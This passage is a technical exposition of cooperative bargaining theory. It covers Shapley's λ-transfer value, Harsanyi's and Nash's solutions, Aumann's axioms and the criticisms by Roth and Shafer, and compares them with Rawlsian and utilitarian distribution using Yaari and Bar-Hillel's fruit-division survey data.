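Ann and Bob can't pay each other in utility. Shapley's method is to pretend that they can, at exchange rates given by weights λ, and then to accept only the rates at which nobody would need to pay anything:

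1. Choose a weight λᵢ for each player.
2. Let each coalition's worth be the largest λ-weighted sum of utilities that its members can reach by themselves.
3. Compute the Shapley value of this game, as if weighted utility were money.
4. Divide each player's share by their weight to get back to the original units.
5. Keep the result if the players can reach it without transfers. If they can't, reject these weights.

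The pizza that Ann and Bob shared on Tuesday has the feasible set F₂, where *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ ≤ 2. Each gets 0 alone. With weights of 1:1, the largest weighted sum is 2, which they reach by giving Ann the whole pizza. The Shapley value splits this equally, so each should have a utility of 1. They can't both have that, because Ann needs half the pizza for it and Bob needs all of it.

| Weights (Ann:Bob) | Largest weighted sum | Utilities after step 4 | *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ | Feasible? |
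|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2 | (1, 1) | 3 | No |
| 1:2 | 2 | (1, 1/2) | 2 | Yes |
| 1:3 | 3 | (3/2, 1/2) | 5/2 | No |

The weights 1:2 pass the test, and they lead to the even split that Nash's rule selects. The two solutions always agree when two players get nothing alone, because the Shapley value then gives them equal weighted gains. With more players, the solutions can differ only if some coalition smaller than the full group can achieve something.

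### Why suitable weights exist

Most weights fail the last step, so we need to prove that some pass. One way is to define a rule for revising the weights. For given weights, the rule starts from a feasible outcome with the largest weighted sum. The transfer each player would need is their Shapley share minus their weighted utility at that outcome. The rule raises the weights of players who would have to receive a transfer and lowers the weights of those who would have to make one. For the pizza with weights of 1:1, Ann would have to make a transfer to Bob, so Bob's weight goes up.

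If the rule leaves some weights unchanged, nobody needs a transfer, and those weights pass. Such weights are called a fixed point, and standard theorems guarantee that one exists if the feasible set is convex, closed and bounded and the coalitions' worths are well behaved. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), in *The Cooperative Solution of Stochastic Games*, prove existence for a version of the solution that covers every game with finitely many players and strategies. But a group that keeps revising its weights may never settle on the right ones, as the quarter circle showed. With three or more players, there may be several solutions, each with its own weights.

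The existence theorem allows some weights to be zero. If Carol's weight is zero, her utility adds nothing to any coalition's worth, and we can't divide her share by her weight. The procedure then requires only that her Shapley share be zero, so her actual utility could be high or low. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, finds the meaning of zero weights unclear and insists on positive ones. Some games then have no solution. In his example, which he calls highly pathological, two players can each guarantee themselves 0 alone, but every joint agreement leaves both below 0.

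### Weights as prices

We can think of the weights as prices in an imaginary currency. At the even split of the pizza, Bob can gain one unit of utility only if Ann gives up two. So suppose a unit of utility costs Ann one coin and Bob two. The whole pizza is worth two coins, and each of them gets one. Ann buys one unit of utility and Bob buys half a unit, which is exactly what the pizza can provide. If a unit cost Bob only one coin, he would try to buy a whole unit, and there wouldn't be enough pizza. This is why Kohlberg and Neyman compare the weights to market-clearing prices.

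Diffractor, in the second post on unifying bargaining notions, builds a solution called the CoCo equilibrium out of such a currency. It starts from the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive, which divides money between two players who can threaten each other. Let *s* be the most they can earn together. Let *d* be the outcome of a contest in which the first player tries to make the difference between their payoffs as large as possible and the second tries to make it as small as possible. The players then receive

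(*s* + *d*)/2 and (*s* − *d*)/2.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob can earn $10 together and nothing apart. Without threats, each gets $5. If Ann can smash Bob's bicycle, at a cost of $1 to herself and $5 to him, then *d* is 4, so Ann gets $7 and Bob gets $3, even though she doesn't smash it.

To find a CoCo equilibrium, we pick a point on the Pareto frontier, use the slope there to set the weights on the players' utilities, and compute the CoCo value with those weights. The point is an equilibrium if this calculation returns the same point. When the disagreement point is fixed, the equilibrium is the Nash solution. Otherwise, the players' threats determine the disagreement point, and Diffractor thinks adopting such a rule automatically would be a terrible idea because it rewards people for thinking up nastier threats.

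Diffractor then shows that, for three or more players, a version of this equilibrium that also applies inside every coalition is the same as a solution Harsanyi published in 1963. In *Fictitious-Transfer Solutions in Cooperative Game Theory*, Myerson credits Harsanyi's paper with the breakthrough that led to the method of imaginary transfers, which can extend any solution for games with money to games without it.

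Harsanyi's solution and Shapley's agree for two players but can differ for three. Harsanyi specifies an agreement for every coalition, including those that never form. Each agreement must be feasible for its coalition without transfers and must share the coalition's gains using the same weights as the full group. Shapley requires only the full group's outcome to be feasible. For Ann and Carol as a pair, he counts their largest weighted sum, even if all of it would go to Carol and she could not transfer any of it to Ann. This simplification makes the λ-transfer value easier to compute, but it is also the source of the best-known objections to it.

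### Aumann's axioms

Aumann showed that we can derive the λ-transfer value from axioms that don't mention weights. His rule assigns to each game a set of outcomes, which he calls values. The main axioms are:

- **Efficiency and scale invariance.** These work as they do in Nash's theorem.
- **Unanimity.** If a coalition can divide a fixed sum only when all its members agree, they split it equally and other players get nothing.
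- **Choice consistency.** If the full group loses some options but a value remains feasible, it is still a value. (This is weaker than the usual set-valued condition, since new values may appear.)
- **Conditional additivity.** If we add a value of one game to a value of another, and the sum is efficient in the combined game, then the sum is a value of the combined game.

Given two technical conditions, the λ-transfer value is the only rule that satisfies these axioms for games in which the full group's feasible set has a smooth frontier.

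Conditional additivity is the most important axiom for understanding the weights. It concerns two games combined into one, where a coalition can add any outcome it could reach in the first game to any outcome it could reach in the second. Suppose Ann and Bob bargain over two identical cakes. An even split gives them (1/2, 1/2) from each cake, for a total of (1, 1). This total is efficient for the two cakes together, so the axiom implies that it is also the solution when they bargain over both at once.

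If the pizza replaces one cake, the separate bargains give (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1/2), which add up to (3/2, 1). But if Bob takes the whole cake and Ann takes the whole pizza, they get (2, 1), which is better for Ann and no worse for Bob. The sum of the separate bargains is inefficient, so the axiom does not apply. The Nash solution for the combined problem is (2, 1).

The two cases differ because the two cake bargains have the same supporting weights, while the cake and pizza bargains have different ones. On smooth frontiers, the sum of two efficient outcomes is efficient exactly when their supporting weights are in the same ratio, so the λ-transfer value is additive whenever the weights agree. A fixed-weight sum uses the same weights in every game, so adding its best outcomes always gives a best outcome for the combined game.

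Aumann needs smooth frontiers because a kink has several supporting weights. In his example, two players who get 0 alone can reach any pair with *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 6 and *u*₁ + 2*u*₂ ≤ 8. The solution is at the kink (4, 2), with weights in the ratio 1:2. A second game has nothing to divide but lets the players transfer utility one for one, so its solution is (0, 0). The two solutions sum to (4, 2), which is efficient in the combined game. But the players in that game can reach any pair with a total of at most 6, so its solution is (3, 3), and conditional additivity fails.

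Choice consistency is more controversial. Aumann defends it with a story about a committee he served on, which had to invite one of three speakers, whom he calls Adams, Brown and Clark. After a long discussion they chose Adams. Aumann then remembered that Brown would be away and suggested reopening the question. The other members, all eminent theorists, thought he was joking, even though one of them had recently criticized the axiom. The story is persuasive if the value is a group decision, but less so, as Aumann acknowledges, if it is an average of what might happen, because removing possible outcomes can change an average. Without the axiom, other rules also satisfy the remaining conditions, but they all select their outcomes from among the λ-transfer values.

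We can read Aumann's theorem as a reason to take the weights less seriously. Shapley treated the weights as part of the solution, along with the payoffs, while Aumann's version uses them to calculate the payoffs. The axioms also don't settle whether Shapley's or Harsanyi's solution is better. Hart reports that formally identical axioms lead to Harsanyi's solution if we apply them to lists of payoffs for every coalition instead of payoffs for the full group alone.

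### Roth's three players

The most influential criticism came from Roth (1980), in *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, who argued that the solutions of both Shapley and Harsanyi can conflict with rational play. Consider a version of his three-player game. Alone, each player gets 0. The pairs can reach these outcomes:

| Pair that agrees | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bob | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
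| Ann and Carol | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Bob and Carol | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The three together can choose any row or a lottery over the rows. Roth's general game replaces 0.3 with a number *p* below 1/2, and 0.7 with 1 − *p*.

Ann and Bob both like the first row best and can bring it about without Carol, yet the λ-transfer value gives everyone 1/3. With equal weights, the utilities in every row add up to 1, so every pair is worth 1, as is the full group. The three players are therefore interchangeable and have equal Shapley values. They can reach (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) without transfers by choosing the first row with probability 11/21 and each of the others with probability 5/21, so equal weights pass the test, and no other weights do.

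The trouble comes from how the procedure values the pairs that include Carol. It counts Ann and Carol as worth 1 together, just like Ann and Bob, but Ann gets only 0.3 from agreeing with Carol. If Carol could transfer part of her payoff to Ann, they might settle on 0.5 each, and Carol would be as good a partner as Bob, but such transfers aren't possible. The procedure still assumes them when it measures Carol's contribution, even though it rules them out in the final outcome.

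Wayne Shafer raised a similar problem for markets in the same year. In a simple version of his example, Ann owns one unit of a first good and Bob owns one unit of a second. Each needs the goods in equal amounts, so each one's utility is the smaller of the two amounts he or she has. Carol owns nothing, and her utility is half the total amount she has of both goods. With equal weights, Ann and Bob are worth 1 together, and so is the full group. Ann and Carol are worth 1/2, because Ann could give Carol her unit. The λ-transfer value therefore gives Carol a utility of 1/6, although she owns nothing and Ann and Bob can reach the same total utility without her.

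*Non-Symmetric Cardinal Value Allocations* adds an exact copy of one agent to Shafer's example. For some positive weights, the two identical agents receive different amounts. This casts doubt on Shapley's idea that the weights are a meaningful comparison of utilities, since the two agents differ only in their weights.

### Replies to Roth and Shafer

Aumann (1985) answered both examples in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*. Roth (1986) replied under the same title, as did Aumann (1986) in response. In his paper on the axioms, Aumann interprets the value as a compromise that an arbitrator might find reasonable, given what all the players and coalitions could do. It doesn't have to be stable, so some coalition might do better by leaving. On this interpretation, it is no contradiction that Ann and Bob could both get more than 1/3 by themselves. But this doesn't explain why they should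 accept the arbitrator's proposal, or why the arbitrator should think it reasonable to take something from both of them for Carol's benefit.

One possible explanation is fear of being left out. Suppose Carol offers Ann an agreement worth *p*, and Ann thinks that if she refuses, there is a probability *q* that Bob will settle with Carol instead. Refusing is then worth (1 − *q*)/2 to Ann, so she should accept if *q* is greater than 1 − 2*p*. If *p* is 0.49, a 3% chance that Bob will defect is enough. Carol then has real bargaining power, and 1/3 each is a plausible forecast of what the players can expect on average. If *p* is 0.3, Ann needs to think that the chance is above 40%, which is odd when Bob wants to agree with her as much as she wants to agree with him. If *p* is 0, she should never accept. But the equal-weight solution is 1/3 each in all of these cases, so fear can't justify it in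 general. (When *p* is exactly 0, giving Carol a weight of zero makes (0.5, 0.5, 0) a second solution, if we allow zero weights.)

Harsanyi's solution does better on Roth's and Shafer's examples, where Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, reports that the difficulties "disappear". We can check this for Roth's game with *p* = 0.3, using equal weights. Each coalition gives its members equal dividends, on top of what they receive from smaller coalitions, up to the limit of what it can achieve without transfers. Ann and Bob each get a dividend of 0.5 from their pair. Ann and Carol get only 0.3 each from theirs, because Ann can't get more than that with Carol, and the same is true of Bob and Carol. These dividends add up to 2.2, but the full group has only 1 to share, so each player's dividend from the full group is −0.4. Ann and Bob end up with 0.4 each and Carol with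 0.2.

For general *p*, Ann and Bob get 1/2 − *p*/3 each and Carol gets 2*p*/3. Her share falls to zero as *p* does, which makes sense because a smaller *p* gives Ann and Bob less reason to deal with her. In Shafer's example she gets nothing, because Ann can't gain from a partnership with her. Still, if *p* is positive, Ann and Bob each get less than the 0.5 they could secure together, so Harsanyi's solution only partly answers Roth's objection.

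Economists expect bargaining in markets with very many traders to lead to the competitive outcome. The λ-transfer value fits this expectation under fairly general conditions, but Harsanyi's solution can fail to. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Harsanyi Values of Large Economies*, constructed a large economy whose only competitive equilibrium is not among Harsanyi's solutions. Shapley's simplification may therefore be less of a problem in large markets than among three people who can talk to each other.

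Harsanyi drew a different lesson in *Comments on Roth's Paper, "Values for Games without Side Payments"* (1980), where he argued that difficulties like Roth's are common among solutions that assume cooperation from the start. He recommended modelling the bargaining itself, including its offers and refusals. Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) did this. Their procedure leads to the Shapley value when players can transfer utility, and to the Nash solution when only the full group can achieve anything. In general, however, it leads to a third solution, the Maschler-Owen consistent value. Accepting both the Nash solution and the Shapley value therefore still leaves several ways to combine them.

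### Coalitions as constraints

Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, treat coalitions differently. They keep Nash's product of gains and measure each individual's gain only against that individual's disagreement payoff. A coalition's threat affects the solution only by ruling out outcomes where the coalition could leave and make all of its members strictly better off. The solution is the outcome with the largest product among those that remain.

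They derive this rule from versions of Nash's axioms and one new condition. The condition applies when only two outcomes are feasible, no coalition can block either of them, and the group's solution includes the first. It requires that there be some way to scale up the players' payoffs, by the same factors in both outcomes and without changing the threats, that keeps the first outcome in the solution. This eliminates rules that mix coalitional threats into the disagreement point.

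In one of their examples, three players can share 1 if they all agree, Ann and Bob can share 0.8 by themselves, and no other coalition can get anything. If Ann and Bob left, they would split the 0.8 evenly, so the full group has to give at least one of them 0.4. The rule gives that person exactly 0.4 and divides the rest equally. Utility is transferable here, so the λ-transfer value is just the Shapley value, and we can compare the two rules as the threat varies:

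| What Ann and Bob can share alone | Vohra and Ray's rule (Ann, Bob, Carol) | Shapley value (Ann, Bob, Carol) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| 0.6 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.43, 0.43, 0.13) |
| 0.8 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | (0.47, 0.47, 0.07) |

When Ann and Bob can get 0.6 together, leaving would give them 0.3 each, which is less than they get by staying. Their threat to leave isn't credible, so Vohra and Ray's rule ignores it, but the Shapley value still takes it into account. When they can get 0.8, Vohra and Ray's rule gives only one of them enough to stay, because that is sufficient to keep the coalition from forming. Two people in the same position then get different amounts, which some readers will find harder to accept than Carol getting a small amount.

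The same rule gives Roth's answer in his game. Ann and Bob can block any outcome that gives both of them less than 0.5, and the only outcome left is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

When a threat binds, the weights are also no longer inversely proportional to the gains. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the reciprocals of the gains are in the ratio 3:4:4, but the supporting weights are equal because the players can transfer utility one for one. The 1/gain formula holds for Nash's rule because the parties can move freely along the frontier. Here they can't make the shares more equal by taking from Ann, since she would then leave with Bob.

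## Yaari's comparison of Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley and Nash

Shapley accepted an outcome only if it had the largest possible weighted total and shared that total fairly. These two demands belong to rival theories of how to distribute benefits and burdens justly. The economist Francis Edgeworth argued in 1881 for the greatest total happiness. The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. Yaari's *Rawls, Edgeworth, Shapley, Nash* (1981) re-examined theories of this kind, and Rachmilevitch's *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution* (2019) lists it among the discussions of Shapley's approach. Shapley's result connects the four names by showing that, if we can choose the scales on which we measure people's utilities, one outcome can satisfy both theories, and that outcome is the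 Nash solution.

### Two theories that need a common scale

Rachmilevitch writes the two aims as functions of what each party gets. If the parties' gains are *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ, Edgeworth's aim is to maximize the sum,

*U* = *g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ,

and Rawls's aim is to maximize the smallest gain,

*R* = min(*g*₁, …, *g*ₙ).

Economists call Rawls's rule maximin because it maximizes the minimum. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) stresses that his criterion is very different from the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty, by which a person picks the option with the best worst case. He gives reasons for his criterion that do not depend on the rule for uncertainty.

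The two theories divide Tuesday's pizza, which is worth 2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, very differently. Edgeworth's rule gives Ann the whole pizza, because every slice is worth twice as much to her. Rawls's rule gives her only a third, because she needs half as much pizza as Bob to reach the same utility, which is 2/3 for each of them.

Both answers depend on comparing Ann's unit of utility with Bob's. If Ann restates her utilities in other units, nothing about her or the pizza changes, but both rules give different divisions:

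| Ann's utility for the whole pizza | Ann's share under Edgeworth's rule | Ann's share under Rawls's rule | Ann's share under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Nothing | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | Any share | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Everything | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Rawls and Edgeworth need slightly different comparisons. Adding 5 to all of Ann's utilities doesn't change which division has the largest sum, so Edgeworth only needs to know how Ann's unit compares with Bob's. Rawls also needs to know which of them is worse off, which is a comparison of levels. In *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, Maskin compares the two theories under full comparability, an assumption that permits both kinds of comparison. In a bargaining problem, we can measure each person's level from the disagreement point, so we lack only the ratio between their units.

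The ratio can come from outside the problem. Edgeworth suggested using the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as the unit. Money is another possible unit. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that utilities are comparable if they stand for what each person would pay for a share of a pie.

### A scale taken from the options

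Shapley instead took the ratio from the problem itself. In the table, his method selects the row where the whole pizza is worth 1 to Ann, because that is the only scale on which one division satisfies both rules. In *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, Rachmilevitch (2014) calls this approach "endogenous weighted egalitarianism".

For two people, every bargaining problem has a rescaling of utilities under which the Nash solution, and no other outcome, has both the largest sum and the largest minimum, but the rescaling can differ between problems. The utilitarian and Rawlsian theories therefore agree only if neither requires a particular scale. Someone who believes that the pizza really is worth twice as much to Ann still has to choose between giving her all of it, which maximizes the sum, and giving her a third, which maximizes the minimum.

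If we have an outside scale, the Nash solution for two people is a compromise between Rawls's and Edgeworth's theories, and Rachmilevitch shows that it leans towards Edgeworth's. Suppose the scale makes each person's best feasible outcome worth 1. The Nash solution then lies between the outcome with the largest sum and the outcome that maximizes the average of the sum and the minimum. Whenever the Nash solution gives two people equal gains, it also has the largest sum, provided only one outcome has that sum. The reverse can fail at a kink in the boundary of the feasible set, where the Nash solution can have the largest sum but give unequal gains. For the inherited house, Nash's and Edgeworth's rules both select renting, at (6, 8), while Rawls's rule selects a lottery that gives each person 20/3. The lean towards Edgeworth is surprising, since Nash assumed symmetry, a mild form of equality,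 and none of his axioms involves a sum.

Rachmilevitch also requires that if adding new options lowers either the smallest gain or the sum, it must raise the other. His reason is that someone who sees merit in both theories should not want the new options to leave both sides with a complaint. For two people, the Nash solution is the only rule that meets this requirement, is scale invariant, and gives both people their best outcomes when they can have them at once.

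With three or more people, no rule meets all three conditions. Nash's rule, for example, fails with the prize worth 6 to Ann, 3 to Bob and 1 to Carol. Suppose at first they can only use a lottery that gives Ann a 1/2 chance of winning, Bob 1/6 and Carol 1/3, or throw away some of the gains from it. Nash's rule picks the lottery with nothing thrown away, for gains of 3, 1/2 and 1/3. If they can then use any lottery, Nash's rule gives each of them a 1/3 chance, for gains of 2, 1 and 1/3. The total falls from about 3.8 to 3.3, and Carol, who has the least, is no better off.

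### Primary goods, power and need

Rawls measured how well off people are by primary goods rather than utility. These are goods such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which people want whatever else they want. Shapley therefore reconciled Edgeworth with maximin for utilities, which is not Rawls's own theory. The result still matters to anybody who accepts maximin for utilities, but it doesn't carry over to primary goods, because we can't freely rescale them. Suppose Ann could earn $2,000 from a field and Bob could earn $1,000 from it. Giving Ann the whole field produces the most income, while maximin for income gives each of them enough land to earn $667. A dollar is the same size for both, so we can't rescale their incomes to make the two answers agree.

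The reconciliation also depends on the disagreement point, which may reflect power more than justice. If Ann would be comfortable without an agreement but Bob would go hungry, Nash's rule gives Ann more for that reason. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) note Rawls's complaint that the bargaining approach lacks a status quo acceptable "from a moral point of view".

The natural reply is to choose the disagreement point on moral grounds. For goods that nobody owns yet, Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider three possibilities: nobody gets anything, everybody gets an equal share, or each person gets only the goods that are no use to the other. In one of their problems, Nash's rule then gives the same person 12, 9 or 6 of the 12 grapefruit. A weight ratio of 1:2 supports the outcome in every case, so the scale doesn't cause the difference. This approach can keep power out of the result,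 but it requires a separate theory of the fair disagreement point, which Shapley's argument doesn't provide.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, suggests another reply. The paper, part of a series defending a version of Rawls's theory, begins with Machiavelli's advice to study power as it is. If a social contract has to survive among people who could abandon it, what they would get by abandoning it matters, even if that is unfair. This gives us good reason to expect some agreements to last longer than others, but it doesn't yet show that the agreements that last are just.

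A rule that takes its scale from the options also cannot take into account the judgment that one person's need is greater. Suppose Bob falls ill and gets only half as much from each slice of pizza as before. Rawls's rule compensates him by raising his share from 2/3 to 4/5. Edgeworth's rule still gives everything to Ann. Nash's rule is scale invariant, so it still splits the pizza evenly.

Rachmilevitch defends this best, by treating scale invariance as a principle of justice. He imagines that every problem involves a different group of people, whose utilities are already on the right common scale. Scale invariance then requires two groups to divide a pizza in the same way if they differ only in how intensely somebody wants it. Neither Ann nor Bob should be able to take advantage of the other for caring less about pizza. On this view, we can compare their utilities but should ignore differences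 in intensity.

That is persuasive if Bob just isn't very fond of pizza, but much less so if he is ill. A group could still give Bob a larger exponent in the weighted Nash product, but it would first have to decide how much his illness should count, which requires a comparison from outside the problem. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, agrees with Harsanyi and others that rational ethics would have little or no content if we could not compare different people's utilities at all.

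### Dividing grapefruit and avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested these rules against people's judgments about fairness. Most of their respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem between 1978 and 1980, mainly aged 18 to 23. At the end of the entrance examination, each applicant got one extra question about how to divide some goods justly and had five minutes to choose an answer from a list. Their answers don't show what people would do with real goods, and the examination may have encouraged applicants to look for a clever solution. But audiences at lectures, most of them with graduate training in economics, usually gave very similar answers.

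In the basic problem, Jones and Smith have to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. They care only about getting as much "vitamin F" as possible, and they can't trade afterwards. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. Smith's body gets only 20 milligrams from either fruit in one variant, and 9.1 in another.

The rules below all give Smith the avocados. They differ in how many grapefruit they give Jones:

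| Rule | Smith gets 50 mg per fruit | Smith gets 20 mg | Smith gets 9.1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Nash solution (nothing for either if they disagree) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (same disagreement point) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Maximin | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Other respondents saw the same numbers as a matter of taste. Jones would pay up to $1.00 a pound for grapefruit and detests avocados, and Smith would pay up to $0.50 a pound for either fruit, or $0.20 in a variant. Another group read that 100 and 50 milligrams were only what Jones and Smith believed about the fruit, and that nobody knew the true amounts. The next table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each division, with a dash where it was not on the list:

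| Jones's share | Needs, 50 mg | Needs, 20 mg | Needs, 9.1 mg | Tastes, $0.50 | Tastes, $0.20 | Beliefs, 50 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 8 | 4 | 17 | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| 12 grapefruit | 2 | 3 | 12 | 35 | 47 | 7 |
| 9 grapefruit | 8 | – | – | 24 | – | 4 |
| 8 grapefruit | 82 | 7 | 6 | 28 | 28 | 51 |
| 6 grapefruit | 0 | 4 | 27 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 4 grapefruit | – | 82 | – | – | 6 | – |
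| 2 grapefruit | – | – | 38 | – | – | – |
| Number of respondents | 163 | 146 | 52 | 122 | 102 | 145 |

When Smith's body got 50 milligrams from each fruit, 82% of respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit, so that both men got 800 milligrams. Only 2% chose the Nash solution, which gives Jones 1,200 milligrams and Smith 600. Shapley's scale counts each of Smith's milligrams double, which makes his 600 equal to Jones's 1,200. But respondents could already compare the two men's shares in milligrams, and nearly all of them did.

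The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also gives Jones 8 grapefruit, so the basic problem can't separate it from maximin, but the 20-milligram variant can. The variant multiplies everything Smith could get by 0.4, which is equivalent to changing units, so no scale-invariant rule changes the division. Yet 82% of respondents now gave Jones only 4 grapefruit. This is strong evidence that people want to compensate for greater need, and that a rule which takes its scale from the options can't do so.

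Respondents didn't always follow Rawls's maximin rule, though. At 9.1 milligrams, maximin leaves Jones with 2 grapefruit. This was still the most popular answer, but 62% preferred a division that was better for him. Yaari and Bar-Hillel expect people to abandon maximin altogether if Smith's body becomes even less efficient.

Answers about tastes were very different. The most popular choice gave Jones all the grapefruit, and the percentage choosing it rose from 35% to 47% when the most Smith would pay fell. Support for the maximin division fell from 28% to 6%. Since the Nash solution and the largest sum both give Jones all the grapefruit, we can't tell whether these respondents were respecting scale invariance or adding up dollars. But 28% still gave Jones 8 grapefruit when this was no longer the maximin division. The comparison is rough because the option of 9 grapefruit was missing from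 the second list. People seem much less willing to compensate Smith for weak tastes than for a poor metabolism, which fits Rachmilevitch's argument that the intensity of a person's wants shouldn't affect their share.

When the numbers stood for beliefs, about half of the applicants chose the division that gives each man 800 milligrams by his own reckoning. Equating these amounts is odd, since Jones and Smith can't both be right about the fruit. But more than half of a group of 44 economists and graduate students did the same, after several weeks to think about it. Another third of the applicants ignored the beliefs and split each kind of fruit evenly. One could object that the even split has to be forced on Jones and Smith, since both would rather have a division in which Jones gets 9 grapefruit and Smith gets everything else. Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider the reply that a moral person would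 refuse the exchange, because each man believes that it would harm the other.

They avoided this complication with a problem about an inheritance of $1,000. Reuben is convinced it is worth $1,200, Simeon is convinced it is worth $800, and neither will find out what the other received. Giving Reuben $600 and Simeon $400 lets each believe he got half. Of 62 respondents, this time from the lecture audiences, 48% chose that division and 52% chose $500 each.

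The needs and tastes problems use the same numbers, so a rule given only the numbers has to treat them alike. Using one rule for needs and another for tastes may not solve this, because Yaari and Bar-Hillel also constructed a second needs problem with exactly the same feasible set as the first. Grapefruit now contain only vitamin F, and avocados contain only vitamin G. Jones needs vitamin F, but his body requires half a milligram of G to use each milligram of F. Smith needs only G.

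Of the 110 people who answered this version, only 37% chose the outcome worth 800 to each man, compared with 82% in the basic problem. The share choosing the outcome worth 1,200 to Jones and 600 to Smith rose from 2% to 38%. That outcome now gives each man 6 avocados, and the even split may explain some of its appeal. The researchers accidentally left one outcome off the new list, but only 8% had chosen it in the basic problem, so the omission can't account for such a large shift. Nash's rule, maximin and every fixed-weight sum treat the two problems identically. No rule that depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point can fit both sets of answers, wherever its weights come from.

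## Which of Harsanyi's axioms the Nash solution breaks

Harsanyi's theorem requires a group to use the same weights for every feasible set, but Nash's rule needs different weights for the cake and the pizza. A group that follows Nash's rule must therefore violate at least one of Harsanyi's premises. If the disagreement point stays the same and everybody gains from agreeing, the group violates only the independence axiom.

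### One ranking for every feasible set

Harsanyi's premises concern a ranking of lotteries, while a bargaining solution just picks an outcome from each feasible set. But there is a ranking behind Nash's choices. As long as the disagreement point doesn't change, we can score every utility vector by the sum of the logarithms of the gains,

log *g*₁ + … + log *g*ₙ.

For any feasible set, the Nash solution is the point with the highest sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains. Multiplying the gains gives the same ranking, but the sum is easier to compare with Harsanyi's because both have one term for each party.

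Nash and Harsanyi both assumed that each individual obeys the expected-utility axioms. Harsanyi's second premise applies the same axioms to the group. The log-sum ranking is complete and transitive because it ranks every lottery by a numerical score. It is also continuous. Suppose the group prefers A to B and B to C. As the probability of A in a mixture of A and C rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's score moves from C's to A's without jumps, so some mixture is as good as B.

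Unanimity holds too. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the lotteries give the same utilities and therefore have the same score. When all gains are positive, a stronger form of unanimity also holds: a lottery that gives somebody more and nobody less has a higher score. This can fail when a gain is zero, because the product is then zero however much the others gain. For example, (5, 0) and (1, 0) both score zero, although Ann prefers (5, 0) and Bob is indifferent. Nakada and Nakamura (2025) avoid this problem in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* by considering only agreements from which everybody gains.

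A group that always picks the top of a single ranking also satisfies choice consistency, since the best option is still the best after others disappear. Nakada and Nakamura prove a converse for feasible sets that need not be convex. Any efficient and continuous rule that satisfies choice consistency always picks the top of one complete, transitive and continuous ranking. Scale invariance then determines the ranking's form. Multiplying Ann's gains by a constant adds the same number to all their logarithms, so the ranking must stay the same when we add a constant to each party's logarithms. Only rankings by a weighted sum of logarithms have this property. The rule is therefore the weighted Nash solution, or the ordinary one if the parties are interchangeable.

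Nakada and Nakamura also question whether a group should always be able to rank its options. Suppose a group can't decide between an equal outcome E and an unequal outcome U with a larger total, so it accepts both. Then a new outcome E′ becomes available that is better than E for everyone but still hard to compare with U. It seems sensible to accept U and E′ and drop E. Choice consistency forbids dropping E while still accepting U, because the group had accepted both. Nakada and Nakamura instead let a group use several weighted Nash rules at once and reject an outcome only if the same alternative ranks higher under every rule. If Ann and Bob can't decide whether her exponent should be 0.4 or 0.6, they would accept any division of the cake that gives her between 40% and 60%. This approach gives up completeness as well as independence. Nash's own rule keeps completeness because its exponents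 are fixed, so it can rank any two outcomes.

Harsanyi's theorem has no counterpart to the disagreement point, and changing that point can change the Nash ranking. In the pizza example, lowering each person's utility from disagreement by 1 moved the Nash solution from (1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.25), so it reversed the order of those two points.

### Where independence fails

Suppose Ann and Bob have inherited a ring that they can't divide, share or sell. If Ann gets it, their utilities are (1, 0), and if Bob gets it, they are (0, 1), so the product of their utilities is 0 either way. If they toss a fair coin for it, each has an expected utility of 1/2, and the product is 1/4. Nash's ranking therefore puts the coin toss strictly above both of its possible results.

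The independence axiom rules this out. The group is indifferent between giving the ring to Ann and giving it to Bob. Mixing each option, half and half, with giving Bob the ring turns the first into a fair coin toss and leaves the second unchanged. By independence, the group must then be indifferent between the coin toss and giving Bob the ring. Expected utility has the same implication, because the value of the toss is the average of the values of its two results, and an average can't exceed both.

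The same thing happens when neither party gets zero. If the loser gets a consolation prize worth 0.2, the product is 0.2 whoever wins, but the coin flip gives each party an expected gain of 0.6, for a product of 0.36. In general, if the group is indifferent between two outcomes with positive gains and the parties disagree about which is better, a coin flip between them has a larger product than either outcome.

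On a graph, the points that the group ranks equally under a fixed-weight sum form parallel straight lines, whose slope the weights set. Under Nash's product, they form curves that bend towards the disagreement point. The halfway point between two points on such a curve lies above it, so the group prefers the coin flip to either point. The slope of the curve, which gives the supporting weights, also changes along it. The group's preference for lotteries and its shifting weights therefore both come from the curvature.

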